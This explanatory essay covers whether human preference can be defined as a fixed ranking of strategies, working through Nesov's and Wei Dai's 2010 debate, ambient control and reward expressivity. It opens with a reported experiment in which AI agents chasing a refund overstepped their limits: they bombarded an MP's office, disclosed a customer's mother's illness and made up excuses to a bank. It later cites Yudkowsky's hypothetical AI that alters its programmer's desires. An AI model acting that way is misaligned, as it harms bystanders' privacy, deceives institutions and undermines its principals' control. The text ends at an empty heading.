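# Can human preference be written down as a fixed object? Input-output maps and the regress in defining preference for a friendly AI

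## The question and the concepts it needs

Defining human preference, a problem in the theory of artificial intelligence, means stating what people want precisely enough that a machine can act well on the statement alone. The problem arises for any AI that goes on acting without consulting its users again, and it is most serious for a *friendly AI*, a powerful AI whose actions reliably serve what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used "Friendly" in this sense, for an AI with benevolent goals. In April 2010 the problem took a mathematical form in an open thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Vladimir Nesov proposed that preference could be a fixed object that refers only to an agent's inputs and outputs, and Wei Dai objected that the plan seemed to postpone the problem endlessly.

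TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* described an experiment from October 2026 in which the evaluation company Vals AI told six AI assistants to get a refund for a cancelled train journey, a week after the deadline for claims. The simulated customer told them to try everything and said that she would do nothing herself. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Fable 5.1 found in a private email that the customer's mother was unwell and told five organisations. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why the customer could not complete her bank's identity checks, while Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve weeks. Vals AI ran each model only once, so the results do not reliably show which model is more restrained. But the customer presumably cared about her mother's privacy, had some view on lying to a bank, and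 would have stopped well before the fiftieth message to the politician's office, and her instruction included none of this.

An available user can fill such gaps as they come up, but people are handing over longer stretches of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents finished 46% of these tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. An AI that acts for years, in situations nobody foresaw, would need a definition that already covers the gaps.

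### A device with four strategies

A simple device with a light sensor and a lamp can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its input is 1 when the room is dark and 0 when it is light. Its output is 1 to switch the lamp on and 0 to switch it off. An *input-output map* is a fixed rule that assigns an output to every possible input, without specifying how the output is produced. With two inputs and two possible outputs for each, there are four such maps.

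| Map | Output when light (0) | Output when dark (1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | The lamp stays off |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | The lamp stays on |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | The lamp burns only in the dark |
| Negate | 1 | 0 | The lamp burns only in the light |

An agent's *strategy* (called a "policy" in machine learning) is its complete input-output map, including outputs for inputs it never receives. For example, a device in a room that is never dark still has some output for darkness. Two devices that behave identically in that room may have different strategies because their outputs for darkness may differ.

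For an agent that acts more than once, the strategy assigns an output to every possible history of observations. If the device acts twice, it may face two histories at the first step and four at the second, which makes six histories and 2⁶ = 64 strategies. If it acts ten times, there are 2,046 histories, and the number of strategies has 616 digits. Nobody could list them all, but a short rule such as "copy the latest input" can still specify one.

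A *program* is a particular way of computing a strategy, and many programs can compute the same one. To compute "copy", the device can pass its input straight through, look the answer up in a two-line table, or negate the input twice, four times, or any larger even number of times. Infinitely many programs therefore compute even this strategy. They all give the same answers, but they differ in how long they take, how they fail when a part breaks, and what intermediate results they hold.

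### Ranking the strategies

Strategies are things an agent could do, and preference concerns which of them are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A *preference ordering* ranks options by such comparisons. The options may be outcomes, histories of the world or, as here, whole strategies. Theorists usually require the ordering to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z.

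The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the device's owner prefers "copy" to "always 1", "always 1" to "always 0", and "always 0" to "copy", and will pay ten cents for any change to a strategy she prefers. An engineer can charge her to switch from "copy" to "always 0", then to "always 1", then back to "copy". She ends up with the strategy she started with and thirty cents less. The argument depends on her always being willing to pay for the next change, and some philosophers reject transitivity as a requirement. Without transitivity, however, an ordering may have no best option, which would make it of little use as a guide to an AI.

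Now give the device an owner with more orderly tastes, a caretaker. She minds a lamp that burns in daylight a little, at a cost of 2, and a dark room without a lamp a good deal more, at a cost of 10. If light and dark are equally frequent, the average cost of each strategy follows at once. "Copy" scores 0, "always 1" scores −1, "always 0" scores −5 and "negate" scores −6. These scores are a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the same procedure in general form. For every input-output map *f* that the agent might implement, the agent computes

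EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events *E*, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The agent finds the map with the highest total, and when an input arrives it returns the output which that map assigns to it.

If only the order matters, the particular numbers are arbitrary. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the caretaker's ranking just as well as the caretaker's own 0, −1, −5 and −6. But the two sets of numbers can lead to different choices when there is risk. Suppose a cheap model of the device works as "copy" with probability *p* and otherwise has crossed wires and works as "negate", while a more expensive model reliably does "always 1". With the caretaker's own numbers, the cheap model is the better choice only if *p* is above 5/6. With the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, it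 is better whenever *p* is above 2/3. An AI that has to choose under uncertainty therefore needs to know the size of the gaps between the four strategies as well as their order. Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern have derived the size of such gaps from an agent's preferences among gambles.

### Three meanings of "input-output map"

Representing a person's preference as an "input-output map" can mean using any of three different objects, and at least one participant in the 2010 thread at first misunderstood which one Nesov meant.

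It can stand for what the person would actually do on each input. Suppose the caretaker used to work the lamp by hand, and out of habit switched it on when she arrived and never switched it off. Her actual strategy was "always 1".

It can also stand for what the person ought to do on each input by her own standards. The caretaker thinks a lamp in daylight is a waste. If she had paid attention, she would have switched it off in the mornings, so her ideal strategy is "copy". In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, with no mention of mental states. Under that definition, she cannot prefer "copy" and fail to act on it. Most economists have not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and now treat preferences as mental evaluations.

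Or it can stand for a ranking of all the possible maps. For the caretaker, the ranking is "copy", then "always 1", then "always 0", then "negate". The shorthand is misleading here because a ranking of input-output maps is not itself an input-output map.

Her actual strategy and her ideal strategy are each one row of the table, while her ranking covers all four rows. The order of the lower rows matters when the best strategy is unavailable. If the sensor breaks, the device can no longer tell light from dark, and only "always 0" and "always 1" remain. The caretaker's ranking favours "always 1", which can't be inferred from her ideal strategy alone. A thrifty neighbour who puts the cost of a lamp in daylight at 10 and the cost of a dark room at 2 has the same ideal strategy, "copy", but would want the broken device to stay off. There are 24 ways to rank four strategies without ties, and six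 of them put "copy" first, so knowing only that "copy" is best leaves six possible rankings. Anyone who has the ranking can read the ideal strategy off the top of it.

### Fixed definitions and unknown values

The 2010 proposal was for a *static* object, one that stays the same while the AI learns and people change their minds. A definition can be fixed before anyone knows what it implies, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to know in advance everything people want.

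Suppose the device runs a program that computes the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, then behaves as "copy" if the digit is even and as "always 1" if it is odd. The program determines a single strategy, which no later event can change. But nobody can tell whether the lamp will be on in daylight until someone runs the program or works out the digit.

A computer settles that digit quickly. Other constants have taken much longer to determine. The busy beaver number BB(5) is the largest number of moves that any halting Turing machine (an idealised simple computer) with five states and two symbols can make. Its value, 47,176,870, was still a conjecture when *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that one especially difficult machine never halts. The wider project had been left with about 30 machines to resolve before it could prove the value. *Determination of the fifth Busy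 Beaver value* (The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) then proved the conjecture with the proof assistant Coq. The proof did not change the definition of BB(5). No general algorithm computes BB(*n*) for every *n*, so a definition can fix a value without supplying any method for finding it.

This kind of ignorance is called *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish it from ordinary empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows the computer's algorithm may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, which she can resolve only by looking at the coin. Or she may be unsure because the algorithm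 computes the parity of a distant digit of π and she has not worked it out, which she can do by thought alone.

Standard probability theory does not allow for the onlooker's doubt about π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that fact follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a claim must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that can be uncertain about such claims. It learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit is a 7, if it has no quicker way to predict the digits, and it refines its estimates as proofs come in. They consider the algorithm too inefficient for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can hold sensible partial beliefs about a quantity that is fully defined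 but whose value is unknown. An AI with a fixed but unevaluated definition of preference would be in that position.

Another reason to want the definition fixed is that an AI may otherwise be able to change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagined an AI with the goal "do what I want", which scores +20 if the programmer weakly wants X and gets 20 units of it, and +60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and gets 30 units of it. If X is scarce and Y is as plentiful as iron atoms, the AI does best by altering the programmer to make him strongly want Y. Yudkowsky compared a calculator that computes 2 + 3 with one that computes the answer to "what does this calculator output for 2 + 3?", for which any output is correct. Similarly, if the right strategy for the lamp device is by definition whichever strategy it ends up following, all four rows of the table are right,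 and the definition gives no guidance. A definition of preference that the AI's own actions can rewrite has the same problem, at least in part.

### Existence, access and authority

Someone who doubts that an AI could act on a fixed ranking of strategies may doubt that people have such a ranking, that anyone could obtain it from them, or that an AI should act on it. Each doubt calls for different evidence.

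It is uncertain whether the ranking exists even for the lamp, because the caretaker may never have compared "always 0" with "negate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of gap in a preference ordering. Some gaps can close in only one way once the person reflects or learns more, and in that case her complete ranking is already there to find, like the digit of π. Others could close in several ways, so the result depends on how she goes about it. Others may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The lamp's four strategies give only six pairs to compare, but the 64 strategies of a device that acts twice give 2,016, and a human life offers far more.

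Whether a ranking is definite is a separate question from whether an observer can discover it. An observer at the door who sees a lamp burning day and night has good evidence of the caretaker's actual strategy but only weak evidence of her ranking, since habit and a real liking for lit rooms would look the same from there. The observer could question her, or in principle study her brain, and still might not recover her ranking, even if it is definite. BB(5) likewise always had a definite value, but finding it took a large collaboration.

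Authority remains open even after complete success with the other two. The caretaker may rank "always 1" so high only because she wrongly believes the lamp costs almost nothing to run, or she may rank the strategies differently ten years from now. Someone else may also have to sleep in that room, and if her ranking doesn't take that person into account, a perfect copy of it won't either.

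## Preference as a ranking of strategies

In the April 2010 thread, Nesov suggested defining preference without mentioning the physical world. Nobody knows the final laws of nature, and they may be uncomputable, so a definition that mentions the physical world may rest on a wrong description of it. Nesov used the term *syntactic preference* for a ranking of an agent's possible strategies that refers to nothing outside the agent.

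### Boxing the agent

Nesov started by treating the agent as a program on an ordinary computer. The program takes inputs and produces outputs, and the definition doesn't include anything in the world outside the computer. He called this "ontological boxing" (an *ontology* is an account of what exists). For a human, the program would be something like a complete emulation of the brain, with nerve signals as its inputs and outputs.

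Next come all the strategies that the program could follow. They are mathematical objects, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could arrange to observe them. Preference is an order on this set. The caretaker's ranking of the lamp device's strategies is a small example. Write each strategy as its output for 0 followed by its output for 1, and her ranking "copy", "always 1", "always 0", "negate" becomes

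01 > 11 > 00 > 10.

This line no longer mentions the lamp or the darkness, so someone who saw only the line couldn't tell whether it was about a lamp or a pump that should run when a water tank is low.

One can then add a world back if that is convenient. Nesov proposed placing the agent in formal "world programs", which call the agent and compute an outcome, and restating the order on strategies as an order on outcomes. He compared this to model theory, the branch of logic that interprets formulas in mathematical structures. For example, there might be two world programs, a cellar that is always dark and an attic that is always light.

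| Strategy | Cellar | Attic |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Lamp on | Lamp off |
| Always 1 | Lamp on | Lamp on |
| Always 0 | Lamp off | Lamp off |
| Negate | Lamp off | Lamp on |

Each strategy produces a different pair of outcomes, so the caretaker's ranking of strategies carries over to the pairs. It would not carry over to outcomes in the cellar alone, because "copy" and "always 1" both light the cellar, and no ranking of outcomes there could reproduce her preference for "copy". Nesov wanted to include all possible world programs, which avoids this difficulty as far as anything can. He didn't require any of them to be the real world. They are a tool for reasoning about the order, and a different set could serve as well.

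### The ontology problem

The box is meant to avoid the *ontology problem*, which arises because people express their preferences in concepts that may match nothing in the true description of the world. For example, a woman might want above all that her soul reach heaven. A programmer could write a utility function that gives 1 to any history of the world in which her soul is saved and 0 to every other history. If there are no souls, an AI with a correct theory of physics will find nothing in its description of the world that corresponds to her soul. It could give every history 0, but then all options tie and the function is useless. Or it could substitute the nearest physical thing, perhaps the pattern of activity in her brain, but then the result depends on a substitution she never approved.

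A LessWrong user called whpearson raised a similar case with Nesov, asking whether a theist with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival. If not, whpearson thought, having a fixed preference would be bad. whpearson also doubted that anyone could have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology.

The idea of "my future self" may be no sounder than the idea of a soul, which a secular reader easily rejects. Imagine a teleporter that scans a traveller, builds a copy of her at the destination, and destroys the original after a delay. She may agree to this before the scan, expecting to wake up at the destination. After the scan, the original is still standing in the booth, and she objects. She had planned for a single future person, but for a while there are two.

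Syntactic preference handles whpearson's case well. The believer's input is 1 if the evidence she eventually sees counts against souls and 0 if it supports them, and her output is 1 if she signs up for cryonics. She has the same four strategies as the lamp device. "Copy" now means signing up if and only if the evidence counts against souls, and she may well rank it first. Her ranking stays the same whatever the evidence shows. Her change of mind about souls is part of the strategy, as a response to one of the possible inputs, and the word "soul" doesn't have to refer to anything.

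Nesov wrote in the thread that syntactic preference solves the ontology problem. It does remove every word that could fail to refer from the definition. But somebody still has to know that "copy" belongs above "always 0", and so that a woman who has only ever hoped for salvation would want her brain preserved if she had no soul. The difficulty is now in ordering the strategies rather than wording the preference, and at that point Nesov had no method for extracting the order from a person.

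### Ranking all mathematical structures

Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed the updateless decision theory that McAllister's formula describes, thought preferences could still refer to the world if they covered every possible world. He developed the idea in an argument with another user, Roko, who had written about the ontology problem on his own blog in 2008. Roko had argued that an agent smaller than the universe can only model it approximately, and so must restate its goals each time it finds a better theory. Wei Dai replied that a goal can be short even if the world is enormous. The caretaker's two costs fit on one line and apply to a building of any size. An agent may be unable to work out which action best serves such a goal, but that is ordinary logical uncertainty and gives the agent no reason to restate the goal.

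On this view, people may face the ontology problem only once, when they or an AI translate vague human preferences into a well-defined form. Roko thought this depended on the structure of reality. He thought there might be a series of philosophical shocks, though he also found a single one plausible. Wei Dai replied by proposing to extend preferences to all possible mathematical structures. The universe will correspond to one of these structures whichever theory of quantum gravity is true, so the ranking will already cover it.

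Roko then described an awkward structure in which every action is followed by every logically possible consequence, because the universe creates endless copies of the agent each time it acts. An agent might still have a preferred action, but that action would have little to do with anything the agent had cared about before. Agents with quite different desires would end up choosing at random. Roko thought the real situation could be close to this if all mathematical structures exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed.

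Wei Dai argued that an agent can still choose rationally if it gives different structures different weights. Roko objected that the agent has to make these weights up, so a theist who gave nearly all the weight to universes with a god in them would be right to pray. Wei Dai preferred to treat the weights as measuring how much the agent cares about each part of reality, though he had not quite given up the idea that some parts are objectively more real or more important. If the weights measure caring, they are part of the preference, and writing down a person's preference requires finding them too.

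Nesov made the more basic criticism that nobody can say what "all mathematical structures" includes, because any foundation for mathematics covers only a portion of what mathematicians could invent. He referred Wei Dai to the philosopher Steve Awodey, who rejects the search for a single foundation. Standard set theory, for example, allows no set of all sets, and since any set can count as a simple structure, it allows no set of all structures either. A stronger theory can treat the sets as one collection, but it will have larger collections that it cannot treat that way. Wei Dai conceded that his phrase glossed over such problems and said he sympathised with Awodey. He thought formalising the notion would be very hard, but saw no reason why it should be impossible. As an alternative, he suggested finding out how people translate their preferences when their picture of the world changes, and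 programming an AI to do the same.

The set of an agent's strategies doesn't have this problem. It is finite for a device that acts ten times and infinite for an agent that acts forever, but it is well defined in both cases. Nesov was right that his ranking had a clear domain and Wei Dai's did not. But if anyone could define Wei Dai's ranking, two agents with different bodies could share it unchanged, because it ranks worlds. A ranking of strategies concerns the inputs and outputs of one program, and an AI doesn't have human eyes and hands. Nesov held that an AI with a person's syntactic preference would produce the outcome she wants, provided she can represent her preference in terms of her own inputs and outputs. If the AI's inputs and outputs differ from hers, someone would also have to establish which of its strategies correspond to which of hers.

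### When two agents share a preference

In his exchange with whpearson, Nesov gave an informal test for comparing the preferences of different agents. Two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done and thought in each *epistemic state*. The term normally means a state of knowledge, so whpearson asked whether it included an agent's knowledge of its own goals. Nesov answered that it includes everything the agent is as a mind.

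whpearson based an objection on that answer. A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI that values only the number of paperclips in existence. If whpearson had its entire mind, whpearson would want to make paperclips, and if the AI had whpearson's entire mind, it would want whatever whpearson wants. The two agree in every state, so by Nesov's test they share a preference, and so do any other two agents. The test fails because a state that includes the whole mind already determines which agent is acting.

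Nesov's repair was to separate the agent who judges from the agent in the state. The person and the paperclip maximiser disagree about what the *paperclip maximiser* should do when it is in one of its own states. Let J(A, C) be what agent A thinks agent C should do, given C's state. Then A and B share a preference if

J(A, C) = J(B, C) for every agent C.

whpearson had in fact written down a version of this formula a few comments earlier. Nesov had first wanted to compare J(A, A) with J(B, B), each agent's judgement of its own case, and then accepted whpearson's version as an informal explanation. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser owns a tonne of steel and a hospital needs beds. It judges that it should make paperclips, and the person judges that it should give the steel to the hospital. They disagree about one C, which is enough to give them different preferences.

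The repaired version works as a test of whether two preferences are the same, and it draws finer distinctions than the discussion required. It distinguishes the caretaker from her thrifty neighbour, who agrees with her about an intact lamp device but not about one with a broken sensor. The caretaker's judgements on six imagined devices, each able to carry out only a different pair of the four strategies, would reveal her entire ranking.

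The test is less useful as a definition, because J(A, C) is a judgement about what C *should* do, and A can make it only if A already has a preference. whpearson raised a related objection, that people with a simple or mistaken ontology would have to judge what agents with an accurate one should do. For example, the believer in souls would have to judge an AI whose entire state describes quantum fields. Nesov replied that programs do not differ in ontology, because each works only on its own computations, whatever an observer takes those to be about. He expected that whether two programs have the same preference would be uncomputable in general, like whether they always give the same output, but provable in special cases such as two copies of one program.

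The comparison with programs makes the test mathematically sound, but it doesn't help the believer in souls. She can't judge the AI's state until she understands it, and by then she may no longer believe in souls. Nesov's description of preference allowed for this, since he took preference to be what a person wants on reflection, with unlimited computing power. The test would therefore have to use the judgements she would make on reflection, so no one can apply it without first having an account of reflection.

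### Preferences that depend on the nature of reality

In the April thread, Wei Dai said he believed that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he didn't know exactly what that meant, and until he did he could not say what his preferences were. He asked what would happen if someone extracted them before he had resolved the question.

Nesov answered that designers should "be lazy!" and, wherever possible, leave problems that people would want solved to the AI instead of solving them in order to build it. The AI would then investigate the nature of reality in the same sense as Wei Dai would. Nesov argued that the designers don't need to know what this investigation is about, as long as the AI ranks strategies as Wei Dai would, including strategies that begin with a long period of philosophy. Wei Dai may know what process of discovery he wants to follow without knowing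 where it leads. In that case, according to Nesov, the process itself defines the preference.

A device whose strategy depends on a distant digit of π has a definite strategy even before anyone computes the digit. Wei Dai's preference is just as definite if the question of what "all possible mathematical structures" means has one answer that any competent inquiry would reach. An AI could then start work without knowing that answer.

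The parallel is weaker if the answer depends on the inquiry. Suppose Wei Dai would settle on one account of mathematics if he read Awodey first and on another if he read a defender of set theory first, and the two accounts would lead him to different preferences. Then "the process he would follow" covers at least two processes, and a definition has to choose between them. Nesov could say that Wei Dai also has preferences about which process to follow, and that his ranking of strategies already includes them. That may be true, but Wei Dai could reasonably say that he doesn't know those preferences either, and his uncertainty may not have a single correct resolution.

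### Preference as a definition

Later in 2010 Nesov put the idea into formal logic, calling the approach *ambient control*. The Alignment Forum's entry on *ambient decision theory* describes it as a variant of updateless decision theory that replaces an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" with first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematical proof. Nesov's agent proves theorems instead of relying on the probabilities *M*(*f*, *E*) in McAllister's formula.

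*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) introduces the method with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Nesov, following a model by Vladimir Slepnev, wrote the whole situation as a program that takes no input. The program contains a copy of the agent, and the predictor is another program that always gives the same output as the agent. Because the whole program takes no input, its result, the agent's winnings, is fixed from the start, like the 87,653rd digit of π. The agent's task is to make that fixed result as large as possible.

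Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) generalises this. The agent reasons in some background theory *S*, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic or of set theory. One set of further axioms, *AX*, defines a constant A, the agent's actual action. Another set, *UX*, defines a constant U, the actual utility. Nesov called *UX* the agent's preference. Neither set needs to mention the other. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form

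[A = X ⇒ U = Y],

where X is an action that it can carry out and Y is a number. When its time runs out, it performs the X that comes with the largest Y.

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only the second box and action 2 taking both. *AX* defines A as the output of the agent's program. Let P be the output of the predictor's program. *UX* defines U as the sum of two amounts: 1,000,000 if P = 1 and 0 if P = 2, plus 1,000 if A = 2 and 0 if A = 1. The agent can also prove that P = A. It now assumes A = 1. Then P = 1, the second box is full, and

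[A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000].

Assuming A = 2 gives P = 2, an empty second box, and

[A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000].

The first statement gives the higher utility, so the agent performs action 1, and U is in fact 1,000,000. If the problem statement treated the agent's own move as the only variable, the agent could argue that taking both boxes adds 1,000 to the total whatever P is, so it should take both. It would then end up with 1,000. Nesov concluded that the problem should not specify how utility depends on the action. The agent has to discover this from the two definitions.

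Once the agent has done so, it has an ordinary utility function F, with F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. F is also unique, because if the agent could prove two different values for the same action, it could prove that the action leads to a contradiction.

### Why the agent must not know its action

The method breaks down if the agent finds out too early what it is going to do. Suppose that it proves A = 1 while it still has time to look for further proofs. The statement A = 2 is then false, and in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent can prove

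[A = 2 ⇒ U = 5,000,000],

which beats the million that action 1 promises, and so it performs action 2. But a theory that includes arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes, so *S* with its added axioms now proves A = 2 as well as A = 1. The theory is inconsistent. An agent with a consistent theory therefore never proves what it will do while it has time to act on the consequences.

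Knowing the utility in advance causes the same problem. If the agent knows that U = 1,000,000 and proves [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000], then A = 2 implies that U has two different values. From that contradiction, the agent can again derive [A = 2 ⇒ U = 5,000,000].

So the agent must not know that A = 1, even though its own theory can prove it. The agent stops searching before it finds the proof, so it can treat both actions as open and reason about each as if it had consistent consequences, although one of the actions is impossible. How to state the time limit precisely was the first open problem on Nesov's list. The discussion under *Controlling Constant Programs* includes a remedy known as the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately performs any action it proves it will not perform. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so an agent whose theory proves only truths can never find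 such a proof.

Proof is also a demanding standard. One reader of the post pointed out that an agent in a complicated world may be unable to prove anything useful about its actions in reasonable time, and would need some way to handle uncertain proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues worked on a similar problem six years later with their algorithm for logical uncertainty.

### From the definition back to the ranking

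"Preference" here means the definition of U rather than its value, because all the information about which action is better lies in how *UX* defines U. If we replace *UX* in Newcomb's problem with the single axiom U = 1,000,000, the value of U stays the same, but the agent can now prove that it gets 1,000,000 whichever action it takes, so it has no reason to leave the first box behind.

The formal version also contains the earlier ranking of strategies, because an action X can be a complete strategy, a single choice of what to do after every possible observation. For the lamp device, let *UX* define U as the negative of the caretaker's average cost across a light room and a dark one. The agent then proves one statement for each of the four strategies, and the value of U in each statement is the caretaker's score for that strategy. Together, these statements contain her syntactic preference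 and the sizes of the gaps between scores, which the ranking alone lacked.

This still brings the outside world back in, because *UX* can define utility in terms of any mathematical structure, including a model of a room with a lamp in it. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* places no restriction on the structure, so axioms about souls are as acceptable as axioms about boxes. Suppose *UX* sets U at 1 when the believer's soul is saved and at 0 otherwise, and the rest of the theory implies that there are no souls. The agent will correctly prove that every action gives 0 and will have no basis for choosing among them, which is the ontology problem again. The formalism shows how an agent could act on a fixed preference once it has the axioms, but not how to choose axioms that describe a particular person.

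## What a fixed representation would have to contain

Before looking for axioms that describe a particular person, one can ask how much information the finished object would have to hold. The simplest candidate is a list of scores, one for each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a numerical reward, usually specifies goals this way, and the caretaker's two costs have the same form.

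### Situations, histories and strategies

Suppose the lamp device stands in a window and a man across the valley watches it to learn whether the room is dark. He can learn this if the device follows "copy" or "negate", as long as he knows which. He learns nothing if it follows "always 0" or "always 1", so he ranks "copy" and "negate" above both. No list of scores for the four cases (lamp on or off, in light or dark) can produce this ranking. "Copy" and "negate" together use each of the four scores once, and so do "always 0" and "always 1", so the two pairs have the same total and the first two strategies can't both score higher than the other two. The caretaker's scores follow this rule, since 0 − 6 = −1 − 5. Such a list can produce only eight of the 24 rankings of four strategies without ties, because the exact opposite of the best strategy always comes last.

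*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals can't be captured by a score that depends only on the current situation and the next action. It describes a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such a score can't capture this goal, because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere both score best, a zigzag of the two scores equally well. The score has to take the robot's earlier moves into account. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the similar example of a person who wants to keep a promise. Whether she should hand over £20 today depends on what she said last week. A programmer could write the promise into the description of today's situation, but that description would then be a summary of her history.

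Ranking histories is still not enough to capture the preference of the man across the valley. If the room is light and the lamp is off, "copy" and "always 0" give the same history, but only under "copy" can he learn from the lamp that the room is light. The value of that history to him depends on what the device would have done if the room had been dark, so the representation has to rank whole strategies.

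A strategy's outputs for inputs that never arrive can matter too. Suppose that a shopkeeper would report anyone who demanded protection money, and that the local gang leaves her alone because it knows this. A list of the situations she meets would not include the threat, so it gives her no reason to rank "report" above "pay". Abel and colleagues show that an ordinary reward function can't rank two strategies differently if they differ only in a situation that neither ever reaches.

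A person may also want to act at random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who wants to be unpredictable should choose each move a third of the time. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), no reward for single moves makes this the only best strategy, because if the even mixture is best, always playing rock is just as good. A map with one fixed output for each input can't describe the mixture unless the input includes something random, like the roll of a die.

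*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal for a learning machine. By definition, a direct ranking of all strategies can express everything the other 16 can, so Nesov had chosen the most expressive form. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive forms efficiently in general. One likely reason is that a ranking of all strategies would be very large.

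### The size of the object

Give the lamp device ten yes-or-no sensors in place of one. It now has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. For each of them it can switch the lamp on or off, so there are

2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸

input-output maps. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could ever write out a ranking with one line for each map. Ten bits is also very little input, hardly more than one letter in a text file, and this device acts only once.

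Storing such a ranking requires compressing it. A score for each output in each situation takes 2,048 numbers and ranks all the maps. If the caretaker cares only about the light sensor, her two costs are enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that a full list of a person's comparisons would take up far too much space and give little guidance in new situations, whereas utility functions are useful in practice because they are compact.

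Compression limits which preferences the object can represent. A million-bit description can pick out at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rankings, a number with about 300,000 digits, while the number of possible rankings of the 2¹⁰²⁴ maps has more than 10³¹⁰ digits. Almost no ranking has a description of practical length, so the proposal works only if human preference is an exception. It probably is, because a person's brain is finite and presumably determines what she prefers. Nesov remarked that a utility function could contain a detailed scan of a human and even run a simulation of the brain. The scan would be a finite description of the person, but the AI would still need a rule for deriving a ranking from it.

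A short description can also leave an AI with a lot of logical uncertainty. Someone may prefer road networks on which a lorry can visit every town by a route of at most 500 kilometres, but checking whether a large network has such a route may take longer than anyone can wait.

### Choices, gaps and numbers

The object must also yield a verdict when an AI compares two strategies, at minimum a choice between them. For example, a woman must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She stays. She may prefer staying, think the options equally good, be unsure, or find that liberty and security have no common measure. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

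The difference affects what an AI should do for her. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra £100 in the second country would make her emigrate, but if they are incommensurable, the money changes nothing. An AI that records only "stay over emigrate" might give up other things she values to keep her where she is. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data used to align AI systems generally have this fault, because people must pick one of the alternatives and can't answer that they are incomparable.

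A ranking with gaps keeps this information. One way to build one is to score each option on liberty and security, and to rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Staying and emigrating are then unranked, so the AI should ask. If it can't ask, it has no guidance. Someone could fill the gaps in advance. According to *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), a ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one that keeps every strict preference if and only if it has no cycle that contains a strict preference. But there may be many ways to fill the gaps. If a person has three options and the only preference is for A over B, the third option can go above both, between them or below both.

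A number for each option holds the most information, including the sizes of the gaps that matter under risk. It also assumes the most about the person. The usual model for learning from human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score *r* and sets the probability that someone chooses A over B at

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If a model gives options A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, it predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, such a model can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Newer models score each pair of options instead, so they can record the cycle. They represent the person's preferences more faithfully, but they don't settle which of the three an AI should choose.

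### Repairing a cycle

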